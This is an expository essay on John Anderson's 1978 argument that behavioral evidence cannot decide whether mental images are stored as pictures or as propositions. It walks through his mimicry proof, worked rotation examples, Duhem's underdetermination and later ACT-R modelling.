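# Anderson's 1978 argument that behavior cannot identify the format of mental representations

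## The 1970s dispute over whether mental images are pictures or propositions

In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), John Anderson, a psychologist then at Yale University, argued that behavior alone cannot reveal the format in which a mind holds information. He claimed that if one theory says people think with something like pictures, another theory could say they think with abstract statements and predict the same responses at the same moments. His argument grew out of a 1970s dispute about mental imagery, the experience of seeing something in the mind's eye when it is not in view. Psychologists disagreed about what kind of stored information lies behind that experience, and Anderson took most of his concepts from their dispute.

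### One letter in two formats

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and that a mind or machine can use. Its format is the kind of structure that holds the information. Anderson described two formats for the capital letter R. The first is a grid of cells, with a 1 in each cell the letter covers and a 0 in the rest. The second is a list of statements that describe R as six segments: a stroke along the top, the upper and lower halves of the stem, a bar across the middle, a slanting leg, and a half circle that joins the top stroke to the bar. The statements also give each segment's end points and length (10 units for the top stroke, for example), the angles between segments, and the direction of each end point from the middle of the stem.

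The grid is a pictorial representation, a spatial array in which neighboring parts of the letter occupy neighboring cells. The list is a propositional representation. Anderson took his criteria for a proposition from logic. A proposition is abstract, it can be true or false, and rules determine whether it is well formed. For instance, the statement STRAIGHT(S1, P1, P2) has a predicate and three arguments, and it is true if segment S1 runs straight from point P1 to point P2. "Abstract" means independent of any particular wording. An English sentence and its French translation would normally express the same proposition, although theorists disagreed about how far this independence should go. Anderson therefore thought it was a mistake to equate "propositional" with "verbal". A string of English words remembered word for word is not a proposition in his sense, and his later defense of pictures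 depends on this distinction.

A grid or a list can answer a question only when a process works on it. A process is an operation that creates, changes or reads out a representation. To find how tall the stem is, a process can look up two lengths in the list and add them, or count filled cells in a column of the grid. Both methods give the right answer, and the time each takes depends on how fast the process looks up lengths or counts cells.

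Psychologists cannot directly observe a grid, list or process in someone's mind. Behavioral data consist of people's responses to particular stimuli and the timing of those responses. Stephen Kosslyn's *On Retrieving Information from Visual Images* describes a typical experiment in which a person forms an image of a lion, hears the word "feet", looks for feet on the image, and presses one button for "true" or another for "false". The data are the choice of button and the delay before the press. What people say about their images is also behavior, and a theory has to explain it like any other response.

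Such data often fit more than one theory. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and better data can reduce it in its ordinary form. Early supporters of a special image code pointed out that people seemed to remember pictures better than words. A separate, better store for images would explain the difference, but so would a difference in how thoroughly people had thought about the material. Later experiments weakened the case for a separate store. People who processed words deeply remembered them about as well as pictures, and pictures kept their advantage only when people could make sense of them. Anderson noted that by 1978 researchers were relying on this kind of evidence less and less. He also saw that a theory with unrefuted rivals is still testable, because data can prove it wrong along with every other theory that makes the same predictions.

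### The two camps

Hardly anyone in the 1970s dispute doubted that people have mental images, though the behaviorist John Watson had questioned whether imagery existed earlier in the century. The dispute was about the format that underlies imagery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes the experience from the picture-like representations that many people suppose cause it, and notes that writers on the subject often confuse the two. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) worried that the pictures people experience might be like lights that flash on the outside of a computer while it adds, varying with the work inside but contributing nothing to it.

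Allan Paivio, Roger Shepard, Kosslyn and James Pomerantz argued for a distinct image code. Paivio's dual-code theory of 1971 proposed that the mind uses two kinds of representation, one visual and one verbal. Shepard studied how people mentally rotate shapes and argued that imagining an object resembles perceiving it, but he did not think this resemblance alone proved that the representation was picture-like. Kosslyn compared an image to the display that a computer program produces on a screen from data stored in another form, and he added that an image of a triangle need not involve anything triangular in the brain. He and his colleagues required the display to depict its object, meaning that parts of the image represent parts of the object. The rear portion of an image of a car represents the rear portion of the car, whereas the word "my" in the phrase "my car" corresponds to no part of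 the car.

Zenon Pylyshyn took the other side, as did Anderson himself and Gordon Bower, who published a joint book on human memory in 1973. They held that a single abstract propositional format underlies both imagery and language. Pylyshyn's *What the Mind's Eye Tells the Mind's Brain* (1973) set off the dispute. In passages that Anderson quotes, Pylyshyn objected that psychologists had borrowed their whole vocabulary for imagery (clarity, vividness, scanning) from talk about pictures. Kosslyn (1983) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the paper pleased psychologists who took their ideas from computing, because descriptions were the easiest thing to program a computer to store.

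Pylyshyn's deeper worry, in *Representation of Knowledge*, was that if a mental representation is too much like the world, something inside the head has to perceive it, which only moves the problem of perception inside the head. He also thought that pictures have the wrong properties, because people remember what they noticed, and they can notice the objects in a scene but not their locations, or shapes but not colors. He preferred to call the representations he favored "structured descriptions" and regretted having called them propositional, since readers kept thinking of sentences. He did not claim to have ruled out the alternatives, but he complained that psychologists had adopted them for poor reasons.

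Kosslyn and Pomerantz (1977) replied in *Imagery, propositions, and the form of internal representations*. They and Paivio protested that no serious researcher believed in a picture in the head. Kosslyn later explained that a mental picture need not be a real picture, because a computer can store a picture as a pattern of points in an array. Anderson was not persuaded, because an array of points was exactly what he meant by a picture, and he could find no other explicit account of what an image was supposed to be. He concluded that the picture metaphor was the imagery theory, and that its supporters had abandoned it too early.

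### Anderson's chessboard

Anderson then defended pictures against objections that he had himself helped to raise. He built a model in the spirit of Paivio's theory as a counterexample to the claim that pictures could not serve as mental representations. The model contains pictures, which are rectangular arrays of dots with a color and an intensity for each dot, as well as strings of words and directed associations that connect strings and pictures. His example was a chess position near the end of a game, represented by several overlapping pictures of parts of the board with labels such as "lower left corner" and "knight attacks king" attached to them. Some regions of the board appear in no picture, and the black king is in the wrong place. Anderson included these faults deliberately, since a theory of images has to allow for incomplete or mistaken memories. He called the model "brazen" and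 would not have proposed it as a serious account of the mind.

One standard objection to the picture theory was that remembered scenes seem to be already interpreted. People can retrieve an image of "my living room" without searching through other images, and when part of an image fades, they tend to lose a meaningful part, such as a light fixture, rather than an arbitrary patch. In Anderson's model, the labels give direct access to the right picture, and each picture covers one meaningful unit, so losing a picture means losing that whole unit.

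Another objection was that mental images are vague in a different way from blurred photographs. Someone may recall which objects were in a room but forget where they stood, while a blurred photograph would tend to preserve the positions and lose the identities. Anderson answered that the model can link two pictures with the word "beside" without specifying which is on the left. He and Bower had once wondered how a person could remember that a room contained a lamp but nothing about its appearance. He now suggested that memory might hold only the word "lamp", a picture of the lamp with the tag "uncertain", or a picture of a typical lamp that the person knows not to treat as a record of the real one.

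Critics also doubted that the brain had room for so many pictures. Anderson replied that nobody knew the brain's capacity, and that a coarse grid or an incomplete picture would take less storage. The non-pictorial model that Pylyshyn favored also needed a lot of storage, since it had a separate entry for every vertex, line, surface and object. Anderson found the complaint that it would be wasteful to analyze a scene and then store it unanalyzed not very convincing either, because people seem to interpret what they see with little effort and could do it again when they recalled the picture.

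These answers depend heavily on the labels and associations. Without them, the difficulties about access and vagueness return, so the model is a defense of pictures only when they are combined with words. Defenders of imagery accepted that limit. Kosslyn and colleagues pointed out that an image of John sitting could stand for John, his head or his bent knees, and that a further image could not settle which of these matters.

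The model's reliance on labels also raises the suspicion that it is propositional. Anderson replied first that if a faithful version of dual-code theory counts as propositional, the two camps were never proposing different things, which is close to what he meant to show. His second reply was that psychologists would not ordinarily call the model propositional, because they distinguished word strings from propositions and had never treated a network of associations as propositional. The first reply is stronger, since the second rests on convention and Anderson conceded that the criteria for a proposition do not always determine whether a given structure is one.

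### The case for a common code

The propositional camp also argued that pictures are superfluous, because the mind needs propositions anyway and propositions can hold whatever a picture holds. Anderson agreed, as almost everyone did, that propositions can hold the information in a picture, but he denied that anyone had shown that the mind needs propositions.

Pylyshyn's main argument started from the fact that people can describe a picture in words and can picture what they read. He inferred that the mind must convert both pictures and words into a third code that resembles neither. Anderson replied that this reasoning leads to an infinite regress. If getting from pictures to words requires a third code, then getting from pictures to the third code requires a fourth, and so on. The mind must therefore convert one code directly into another at some point, and it may be able to do so between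 pictures and words.

A defender could stop the regress by saying that only codes as different as pictures and words need an intermediate code. But the defender would then have to explain why propositions are closer to both pictures and words than pictures and words are to each other, and the argument from translation doesn't explain this. Anderson allowed that a common code might make translation more efficient, though nobody had done the analysis to show it. With two codes, a common code is less efficient by the simplest count, because it takes four routines while direct translation takes two, one in each direction.

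Anderson and Bower had relied on a different observation, that people tend to remember what a sentence meant but forget its wording, and may be unsure whether it was active or passive. Storing abstract meanings would explain this, but Anderson now listed other explanations. A listener might store a picture of the event, such as a boy hitting a girl, or convert every sentence to the active form before storing it. The listener might even store the exact words but ignore a difference that seldom matters. Anderson thought the best argument for propositions came from reasoning, because rules of inference are fewer and simpler when differences in wording are removed. Yet experiments had found that irrelevant details of wording affect how quickly and how well people draw conclusions, which suggests that human reasoning may not be so abstract.

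Anderson also found the arguments for pictures unconvincing. Many people consider the picture-like quality of their images the most convincing evidence. Anderson answered that a computer program could produce the same reports of picture-like images from a store of propositions, and he asked whether someone whose mind is "swarming with ideas" must have a mental representation of a swarm of bees. He thought the reaction-time experiments of Shepard, Kosslyn and others were equally compatible with both formats.

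Kosslyn had conceded part of this three years earlier. He wrote that something like a display seemed necessary to explain what having an image is like, but perhaps not to explain how imagery functions in thought. He left it to future experiments to show that a display was necessary for that too. In 1979 Kosslyn and colleagues observed that neither Pylyshyn's arguments nor the replies to them had yet moved many people from the position they already favored. They responded by running more experiments and building a more detailed theory, which made sense if the dispute had stalled for lack of evidence. Anderson suspected that it had stalled because no behavioral experiment could, even in principle, tell the two formats apart.

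## Anderson's proof that one representation can copy another

To support this suspicion, Anderson gave a general method for copying. It takes a theory of format and processes and builds a second theory with a different format, changing the processes to compensate so that both theories predict the same responses. He had made a similar argument in his 1976 book *Language, Memory, and Thought*. In the 1978 report he generalized it and tried to show more clearly why the copying works. *Psychological Review* published the article later that year under a shorter title, *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*. In the report, Anderson already thanks an anonymous reviewer and includes an instruction to the typesetter, which suggests that the report's proof is close to the published one.

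The algebra takes only a few lines, but it is harder to say which formats the construction covers and whether a psychologist would propose anything like the copy it produces.

### The parts of a model

Let I be the set of internal states that a theory allows. If a theory says that people store black-and-white pictures on a 3×3 grid, then I contains 512 arrays, because each of the nine cells can be filled or empty. Other theories allow infinitely many states. Three processes connect these states to the outside world:

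- Encoding (E) takes a stimulus S to an internal state, E(S).
- Transformation (T) takes one internal state to another.
- Decoding (D) takes an internal state to a response.

Behavioral data cover only the two ends of this chain, the stimulus and the response. A person may respond to several things together after seeing them at different times. Anderson allowed for this by treating a combination of states as a single state, so T can take two states at once and produce a third. He thought the scheme was general enough to include everything that mattered in the dispute about imagery.

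The set I predicts almost nothing by itself. For example, a theory that people think in predicate calculus, the logician's notation of predicates and arguments, predicts little until it also specifies when someone will be in the state give(John, Mary, ball). A theory that assigns this state to readers of "John gives the ball to Mary" is very different from one that assigns it to readers of "Fred eats pizza". Anderson therefore counted E, along with I, as part of the theory of representation. T and D make up the theory of processes.

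### The condition on the copying format

Asterisks mark the parts of the copying model, which are I*, E*, T* and D*. Someone who wants to build a copy may choose I* and E*, but not quite freely. The choice has to satisfy a condition that Anderson called preservation of internal distinctions. There must be a mapping f from the states in I to the states in I*, and it must have two properties:

1. f has a computable inverse, f⁻¹. This means that some definite procedure can start from a state of the copy and recover the original state.
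2. E(S) = f⁻¹(E*(S)) for every stimulus S. If the copy encodes a stimulus and f⁻¹ translates the result back, the outcome is the state that the original model would have been in.

Therefore, if two stimuli produce different states in the original, they also produce different states in the copy. Suppose E* maps a circle and an ellipse to the same state. Since f⁻¹ translates that state back into only one original state, E must also map both to the same state.

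The condition allows the mapping f to be any code that can be decoded without error, so the states in I* don't have to resemble the states in I.

### The derivation

Once f is available, the processes of the copy follow from it. Anderson defined them like this:

T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

D* = D ∘ f⁻¹

The small circle means "after", so each formula runs from right to left. To transform a state, the copy translates it back into the original format, applies the original transformation, and translates the result into its own format. To respond, it translates the state back and applies the original decoding.

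The table shows one stimulus going through two transformations to a response. The original model passes through states x₀, x₁ and x₂, and y₀ is the first state of the copy.

| Stage | Original model | Copying model |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | E(S) = x₀ | E*(S) = y₀, and f⁻¹(y₀) = x₀ by the condition |
| First transformation | T(x₀) = x₁ | T*(y₀) = f(T(f⁻¹(y₀))) = f(T(x₀)) = f(x₁) |
| Second transformation | T(x₁) = x₂ | T*(f(x₁)) = f(T(f⁻¹(f(x₁)))) = f(T(x₁)) = f(x₂) |
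| Decoding | D(x₂) = R | D*(f(x₂)) = D(f⁻¹(f(x₂))) = D(x₂) = R |

In each row f⁻¹ cancels the f from the row before, so the pattern continues for any number of transformations. The copy gives the same response R, and each of its intermediate states corresponds to a state of the original. Anderson pointed out that this is stronger than matching responses alone. If the two models take the same number of steps, the copy can also match the original's response times, provided each of its steps can take exactly the same time as the step it copies.

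### Copying in one direction and in both

Anderson described f as one-to-one but used the term loosely. In a footnote he allowed an inverse to pick any one of several inputs that an encoding had put into the same state, and he admitted that this usage "may not be totally conventional". Elsewhere he treated whether each original state has only one counterpart as a further question. The derivation holds either way, because it requires only that f⁻¹ give a single value for each state of the copy.

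This difference determines whether copying works in one direction or both. Suppose one model stores the shape of a printed letter and another stores its shape and ink color. A red R and a blue R produce different states in the second model, but f⁻¹ maps both to the same state in the first. The second model can therefore copy the first by ignoring color. The first can't copy the second if the second outputs "red" for one letter and "blue" for the other, because the first model's D* would have to give two outputs for the same state.

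When f pairs every state of each model with exactly one state of the other, each model can copy the other. Anderson claimed that this mutual mimicry holds between propositional theories and the dual-code theory, with its pictures, word strings and associations, because it "seems" possible to give every dual-code representation its own propositional version. He based this premise, which the proof can't establish, on the common assumption that propositions can express any well-specified information. He considered deriving that assumption from the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that an idealized computer can carry out any exactly specified procedure. But he thought the derivation gave an unsatisfactory way of turning information into propositions, so he left the assumption as a separate conjecture.

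In the other direction, pictures of a fixed size could not copy a propositional format that has rules for building longer statements from shorter ones. Such a format allows unlimited statements, but a 3×3 grid has only 512 states, so no mapping f could give each statement its own grid. A dual-code model avoids this problem because its word strings and associations can also grow without limit.

Anderson also described an extreme case in which the copying model stores a replica of the stimulus. Here f is E⁻¹ and f⁻¹ is E, so the copy does the original model's encoding only when it transforms the state or responds. He concluded that the method applies to virtually any theory, whether or not it concerns imagery.

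### An L-shaped figure in two formats

As a small example, the recipe can be applied to two figures on a 3×3 grid. Filling the left column and the middle cell of the bottom row makes an L, and filling the right column and the same middle cell makes its mirror image. Each figure can be upright or rotated clockwise by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which gives eight arrays. The table lists each array's rows from top to bottom, with 1 for a filled cell and 0 for an empty one. The second format describes each array by a shape and an angle, and f pairs each array with the description beside it.

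| Array | Description | Quarter turns to upright (k) | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 / 110 | (L, 0°) | 0 | 400 ms |
| 111 / 100 / 000 | (L, 90°) | 1 | 550 ms |
| 011 / 001 / 001 | (L, 180°) | 2 | 700 ms |
| 000 / 001 / 111 | (L, 270°) | 3 | 850 ms |
| 001 / 001 / 011 | (mirror, 0°) | 0 | 400 ms |
| 000 / 100 / 111 | (mirror, 90°) | 1 | 550 ms |
| 110 / 100 / 100 | (mirror, 180°) | 2 | 700 ms |
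| 111 / 001 / 000 | (mirror, 270°) | 3 | 850 ms |

Suppose a person has to say whether a figure is an L or its mirror image. In the array model, T rotates the grid counterclockwise, a quarter turn at a time, until the figure is upright. Stopping at the right point does not require recognizing the figure, because the bottom row has two filled cells when either figure is upright and zero, one or three when it is tilted. D then compares the array with a stored upright L and gives the answer. If each turn takes 150 ms and everything else takes 400 ms, a response that needs k turns takes 400 + 150k ms.

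The recipe now gives the processes of the description model. Starting from (mirror, 180°), f⁻¹ produces the array 110 / 100 / 100. T turns this into 000 / 100 / 111, and f translates the result into (mirror, 90°). Only the angle has changed, so T* can skip the arrays and subtract 90 degrees at a time until the angle is zero. D* then reads off the shape. If each subtraction takes 150 ms and everything else takes 400 ms, both models take 400, 550, 700 and 850 ms for angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Every array that the first model passes through also has a matching description in the second.

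The copy is exact, but it is not a sensible theory of how anyone does the task. The description already contains the word "mirror" before the first subtraction, so D* could answer immediately, and the subtractions only use up time. In the array model, the turns are useful because the model has no tilted figures in memory to compare with the one shown. In the description model, E* does this work instead, and must somehow recognize both the shape and the angle as soon as the figure appears. The condition on f doesn't limit how much work E* may do.

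Anderson called his result an existence proof. It shows that at least one suitable pair of processes exists, but not that the formula for T* is the simplest possible. He accepted that if f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹ were the simplest T* for some theory, this would be a reason to reject the copy, though he said he had always found a simpler one in actual examples.

### Anderson's rotated letters

Anderson's example was an experiment that Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard published in 1973. People saw a letter, usually tilted, and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. In such experiments, decisions take longer the further the object is from upright, and the increase is often close to linear. Many psychologists took this as evidence that people rotate a mental picture.

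His imagery model stores the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s. The stimulus is also a grid, so E leaves it unchanged. At each moment T rotates the grid by a small angle around its center. When the letter is upright, D compares it with a stored upright letter and answers yes if the filled cells match closely enough. Anderson noted that it is hard to know a letter is upright before recognizing it, and he assumed, as others had, that some features of letters make this possible.

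The propositional model uses the list of statements about line segments. For R the list has 24 statements, and 19 stay the same when the letter rotates. The other five give the directions of end points from the middle of the stem, which serves as the letter's center. In an upright R, the top of the stem is at 90 degrees, the right end of the top stroke at 63, the end of the crossbar at 0, the foot of the stem at 270 and the foot of the slanting leg at 315. Rotating the letter 10 degrees counterclockwise adds 10 to all five numbers.

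E* is a program that finds lines in a picture and lists them. Anderson said that such programs already existed and would be simple for clean displays with few kinds of line. Because E leaves the grid unchanged, f is the same as E*, and f⁻¹ redraws the letter from the list. Taken literally, the formula for T* would redraw the letter, rotate the drawing by a small angle and list all its lines again. But this only changes five numbers, so T* can change them directly. Each small change then corresponds to one small rotation, and response times rise in the same way. Anderson thought changing an angle gradually was no more arbitrary than rotating a picture gradually, and he found the propositional model more plausible.

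This example is better than the L-shaped figure because the list does not give the answer. The line finder works before anyone has recognized the letter, so it can't label the figure "R" or "mirror R". A normal letter and its mirror image have the same segments, lengths and angles, and once both are upright they differ only in the directions of some end points. The process must therefore compare the list with a stored one to determine whether the letter is normal or mirrored.

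The propositional model doesn't need to rotate a tilted R to tell whether it is normal or a mirror image. In a normal R, the end of the crossbar is 90 degrees clockwise from the top of the stem. In a mirror image, it is 90 degrees counterclockwise. Tilting the letter changes both directions by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Once the model has matched the parts of the letter to the parts of the stored R, it can subtract one direction from the other and answer at once, however far the letter is tilted. The model predicts slower answers for tilted letters only because Anderson added a rule that the angles must change in small steps before the comparison.

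Citing Anderson's article, Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) conceded that results on rotation were "not difficult to explain" without picture-like images. But they argued that imagery theories had predicted the results and explained them more elegantly.

### How Anderson built the mapping

The derivation assumes that f exists. For pictures and lists of lines, one can describe f directly, but Anderson wanted a method that would work for theories in general. His method starts with a state of the original model, finds a stimulus that E would encode as that state, and encodes that stimulus with E*. In symbols, f = E* ∘ E⁻¹, and similarly f⁻¹ = E ∘ E*⁻¹.

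The method works only if E⁻¹ and E*⁻¹ are computable. Anderson insisted on this because a theory cannot specify a process that no computer could carry out. To meet this requirement, he assumed that E and E* are primitive recursive, which roughly means that a program can compute them using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. Such a program always finishes within a limited time, whereas one that searches until it finds something may run forever. Anderson found it hard to imagine that any process in the brain would fall outside the primitive recursive functions.

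The assumption makes the inverses computable because it permits a brute-force search. To find E⁻¹ of a state, a program can go through all possible stimuli in order, encode each one with E, and stop when the result matches the state. Because E always finishes, the search will eventually find a stimulus that produces the state, if one exists. This search works with any encoding that always finishes, so the assumption is stronger than the argument requires.

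The assumption shows that a program for the copy exists, but not that a brain could run it in the time a person takes to judge a letter. Searching the 512 arrays of a 3×3 grid is easy, but a 100×100 grid has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ arrays, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The time limit on E also doesn't carry over to E⁻¹, since the inverse of a primitive recursive function need not be primitive recursive. Anderson anticipated this objection and replied that nobody would have to compute f by this general method. A more direct translation should be possible, for instance from a picture into propositions. That is reasonable for pictures, but it requires knowing something about the two formats, which the general method was supposed to make unnecessary.

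### States that no stimulus produces

The method also has a gap, because E⁻¹ is defined only for states that some stimulus produces, and T may lead to others. Suppose someone sees the upright L and then its upright mirror image, and has to imagine one on top of the other and name the result. In the array model, T combines 100 / 100 / 110 and 001 / 001 / 011 into 101 / 101 / 111, which looks like a U. None of the eight stimuli produces this array, so E* ∘ E⁻¹ assigns it no description. The description format also has no unused description for it, since all eight already represent stimuli.

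The derivation still works for any f that covers every state the model passes through, but Anderson's method doesn't always provide such an f. One remedy is to count all possible stimuli, not just those in the experiment. An experimenter could show someone a U, and E would then produce the missing array. This suits theories of imagery, because their supporters think that imagining an object puts people in much the same state as seeing it. It is less convincing for a state that records, for example, that a person has turned a figure twice without finding an answer, because it isn't clear what stimulus would put someone directly into that state.

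The other remedy is to define f without going through the stimulus, which is easy for arrays. Nine statements, such as "the top left cell is filled" and "the center cell is empty", describe any 3×3 grid exactly, and they meet Anderson's criteria for propositions. Such lists cover all 512 arrays, including the U, however the model reached them. A propositional copy therefore always exists for pictures on a grid.

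But this copy is hardly the theory that propositional theorists had in mind, because it records the picture cell by cell and leaves out lines, objects and the relations between them. They wanted descriptions that capture what a person notices in a scene, and such descriptions aren't guaranteed to cover every state. Anderson's list of line segments is closer to what they wanted than the list of cells, but it suits clean letters and not arbitrary patterns.

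Anderson's treatment of combined states needs a similar repair. If the original model combines states x and y, the copy has f(x) and f(y), and T* must be able to treat this pair as the counterpart of the combination. Anderson showed this requirement in a diagram but did not list it as a condition. Translating x and y separately and keeping the results together usually satisfies it.

### Details that a description leaves out

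Descriptions often contain less than pictures. Kosslyn and colleagues pointed out that a picture-like image must show a shape at some size and in some orientation, whereas a description can give the shape alone. Such a description fails Anderson's condition whenever the picture model distinguishes orientations, because several arrays then share one description and f⁻¹ can't recover them all.

In the example with the L, this would mean shortening (L, 90°) to L and (mirror, 90°) to mirror. The shortened descriptions are enough to choose the right answer for all eight figures but not to predict the response times, because each description now stands for four figures that should take 400, 550, 700 and 850 ms. No process that starts from the same state for all four can produce the right time for each. Losing a detail therefore matters only if the original model uses it in a way that affects the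 data, so the condition is sufficient for copying but not always necessary. Anderson said only that the condition excludes some formats from the guarantee.

A propositional theorist can restore the guarantee by adding the angle to the description. The proof requires only that the copying format can hold the information, even if, unlike a picture, it doesn't have to.

Some details are harder to restore. For the letters, Anderson had to show that redrawing a letter from its list of lines gives back the original grid, which he called "clearly true". This holds if the list keeps every detail, but a line finder might well ignore a stray filled cell, and the redrawn letter would then differ from the one the person saw. Small rotations also cause a mismatch, because the cells of a rotated letter rarely line up with the grid. The picture model has to round their positions, which leaves slightly ragged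 letters, while the list of angles stays exact. The two models then correspond only approximately from step to step.

The approximation is good enough for this task because, as Anderson noted, a letter and its mirror image are very different on both of his measures for comparing letters, so the measures needn't match exactly. They would have to agree more closely if people had to tell very similar figures apart. Anderson said the general proof shows that this is possible, which is right as long as the list of lines keeps whatever the picture model uses to tell the figures apart. The proof assumes that it does. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, listed five fallacies in the argument, including the belief that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories.

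## Why a format is tested only together with its processes

Anderson expected some readers to dismiss his proof as "so much blind formalism". To persuade them, he reexamined the experiments that imagery theorists had offered as evidence for pictures. He argued that each result supported an assumption about a process, and that the process was not specific to pictures.

Both sides already accepted that a format predicts nothing until someone specifies its processes. Pylyshyn had written that the proper thing to analyze was a representation paired with a process, though he continued to argue for structured descriptions. An experimenter who accepts this can still test a format by first finding out about its processes in some other way. Anderson made a stronger claim. If his proof holds, even a model that accounts for all the behavior psychologists could ever observe can be matched by models in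 other formats, and no further experiment can favor one format over another.

Kosslyn and Pomerantz had complained that propositions were too powerful, because a theorist could use them to predict almost any finding or its opposite. Anderson replied that two theories can share a format and make opposite predictions, and that the existence of one does not count against the other.

Kosslyn and Pomerantz also argued that different formats suit different questions. A map quickly shows whether three cities lie on a straight line, while a chart of distances is better for finding the length of a flight from New York to Los Angeles to Miami. Anderson answered by changing the processes used with each format. Someone with the chart can check whether two of the distances add up to the third. If they do, as with 100, 150 and 250 miles, the cities lie on a line. Someone with the map can measure the flight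 with a string marked in miles. Which format is faster depends on how quickly a person or machine can add, scan and measure.

### Duhem's groups of hypotheses

Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem made a related argument in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. He said that a physics experiment never tests one hypothesis by itself, because physicists need other hypotheses to derive a prediction from it. In one of his examples, the physicist F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibrations in polarized light run parallel to its plane of polarization. O. Wiener worked out that, if so, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should combine with the incoming beam to make light and dark bands. He ran the experiment and found no bands.

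Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong, but he had also assumed that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of light's vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that physicists could keep Neumann's hypothesis if they measured brightness by average potential energy instead. The experiment therefore showed that at least one assumption was false, but not which one. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking him apart, rather than to a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel separately.

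In the imagery dispute, the format corresponds to Neumann's hypothesis and the processes to the assumption about energy. But Duhem's argument doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a replacement for the assumption tested together with a hypothesis. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argued that Adolf Grünbaum and others had misread Duhem as claiming that changing other assumptions can always save a hypothesis.

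Such rescue attempts have had mixed results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an eighth planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but that strategy failed, and the problem remained until Einstein's general theory of relativity resolved it.

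Anderson's proof replaces this search with a formula. Once one pair of format and processes fits the data, the formula for T* gives the processes another format needs to fit the same data, provided that the format meets his condition. The formula doesn't help if no pair fits, because there is no pair to copy.

The recipe also connects two problems that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes: deciding which assumption to blame when a prediction fails, and choosing between theories when the same evidence supports both. Duhem's example is about the first problem, while the imagery dispute was mostly about the second. In Anderson's argument, the choice is impossible because theorists are free to change the processes.

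Physicists have less of this freedom, because anyone who changes the assumption about brightness must accept the change in every other experiment that measures light. A central question in Pylyshyn's later reply to Anderson was whether psychologists could find similar independent limits on mental processes.

### Rotation in small steps

People take longer to judge tilted letters, and to decide whether one object is a rotated version of another, when the angle is larger. In 1977, Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz built a computer model of imagery that rotates an image in small steps.

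A propositional model can change an angle in equally small steps, but Kosslyn and Pomerantz objected that propositions don't require them. They argued that a process could turn a described object 180 degrees by simply reversing all the relations, so that "right" becomes "left". A 45-degree turn should be harder because it requires more complicated substitutions, yet people take longer to turn an image 180 degrees than 45 degrees.

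Anderson asked why even a mental picture should rotate gradually. In a program like Kosslyn and Shwartz's, rotating an image 180 degrees in one step takes no more computing than rotating it 10 degrees. Unlike a printed photograph, an array of numbers in memory doesn't have to pass through the angles in between.

The objection about 180 degrees also applies to arrays. To turn a grid by 180 degrees, a program only has to read its cells in reverse order, so that 100 / 100 / 110 becomes 011 / 001 / 001. A 45-degree turn is harder because the cells no longer line up with the grid and the program has to round their positions. Among descriptions, the objection applies only to those that use words such as "left" and "above". If a description gives directions as numbers, adding 180 is as easy as adding 45.

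In both models, the slower responses follow from the rule that each step covers a small angle and takes a fixed time. In a made-up example that separates this rule from the format, one turning operation takes 20 ms, whatever angle it covers, and everything else takes 450 ms. The table shows the response times for letters at four angles.

| Format | Process | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
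| Picture | Turns 10° at a time | 450 ms | 570 ms | 690 ms | 810 ms |
| Picture | Turns the whole angle at once | 450 ms | 470 ms | 470 ms | 470 ms |
| Propositions | Turns 10° at a time | 450 ms | 570 ms | 690 ms | 810 ms |
| Propositions | Turns the whole angle at once | 450 ms | 470 ms | 470 ms | 470 ms |

The rise with angle disappears when the process changes but not when the format does. The human results are therefore evidence against a process that turns the whole angle at once, whether the mind stores a picture or a description.

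*Modelling mental imagery in the ACT-R cognitive architecture* (Peebles, 2019) describes a model that fits real response times without a picture in the 1970s sense. The model is built in ACT-R, a later version of Anderson's own computer theory of the mind. It stores the outline of a shape as a list of x and y coordinates. It then rotates the coordinates by a fixed amount, checks whether they match the target, and repeats until the match is close enough.

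Peebles ran the model 50 times at angles from 0 to 180 degrees and compared it with results Larsen published in 2014. The model accounted for about 98 percent of the variation in people's average times. Peebles placed the model's format between an array of pixels and a set of discrete symbols.

The fit depends on choices about the process. For example, Peebles set the time for changing the stored shape at a tenth of a second, half the usual value in ACT-R, because a small rotation seemed simpler than the tasks on which the usual value is based. The result is good evidence that a process of small steps can explain the times, but it gives little reason to prefer coordinates to a grid.

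### Details of small images

In Kosslyn's 1975 experiments, people imagined an animal at a large or small size and then looked for one of its features. Kosslyn and colleagues report that people took longer with small images and often said they had to "zoom in". Kosslyn also found that people took longer when they imagined the animal next to a more complex object.

Kosslyn explained the effect of size by saying that the image has a limited grain. If an image is like a display with a fixed number of cells, a small animal covers fewer of them and loses detail. He compared this with how details are hard to see on small objects, but Anderson pointed out that Kosslyn hadn't shown that vision has this difficulty over the sizes he used.

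In the propositional reading, people who form a small image activate fewer propositions about the animal. If the one they need isn't active, they have to search long-term memory for it, which takes time. A complex object next to the animal has a similar effect, because it takes up some of the limited number of propositions that can be active at once.

Kosslyn and Pomerantz called this ad hoc and asked why anyone should retrieve less information when told to imagine something small. Anderson replied that the picture theory's limit on grain was just as ad hoc, since one might have expected small images to have a finer grain. If the cells shrank along with the animal, a picture theory would predict no effect of size.

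Anderson thought the limit on complexity was less ad hoc in the propositional model. His 1976 theory, ACT, already limited the number of active propositions for reasons unrelated to Kosslyn's experiments, but imagery theorists often said people could process images all at once, with no limit on capacity.

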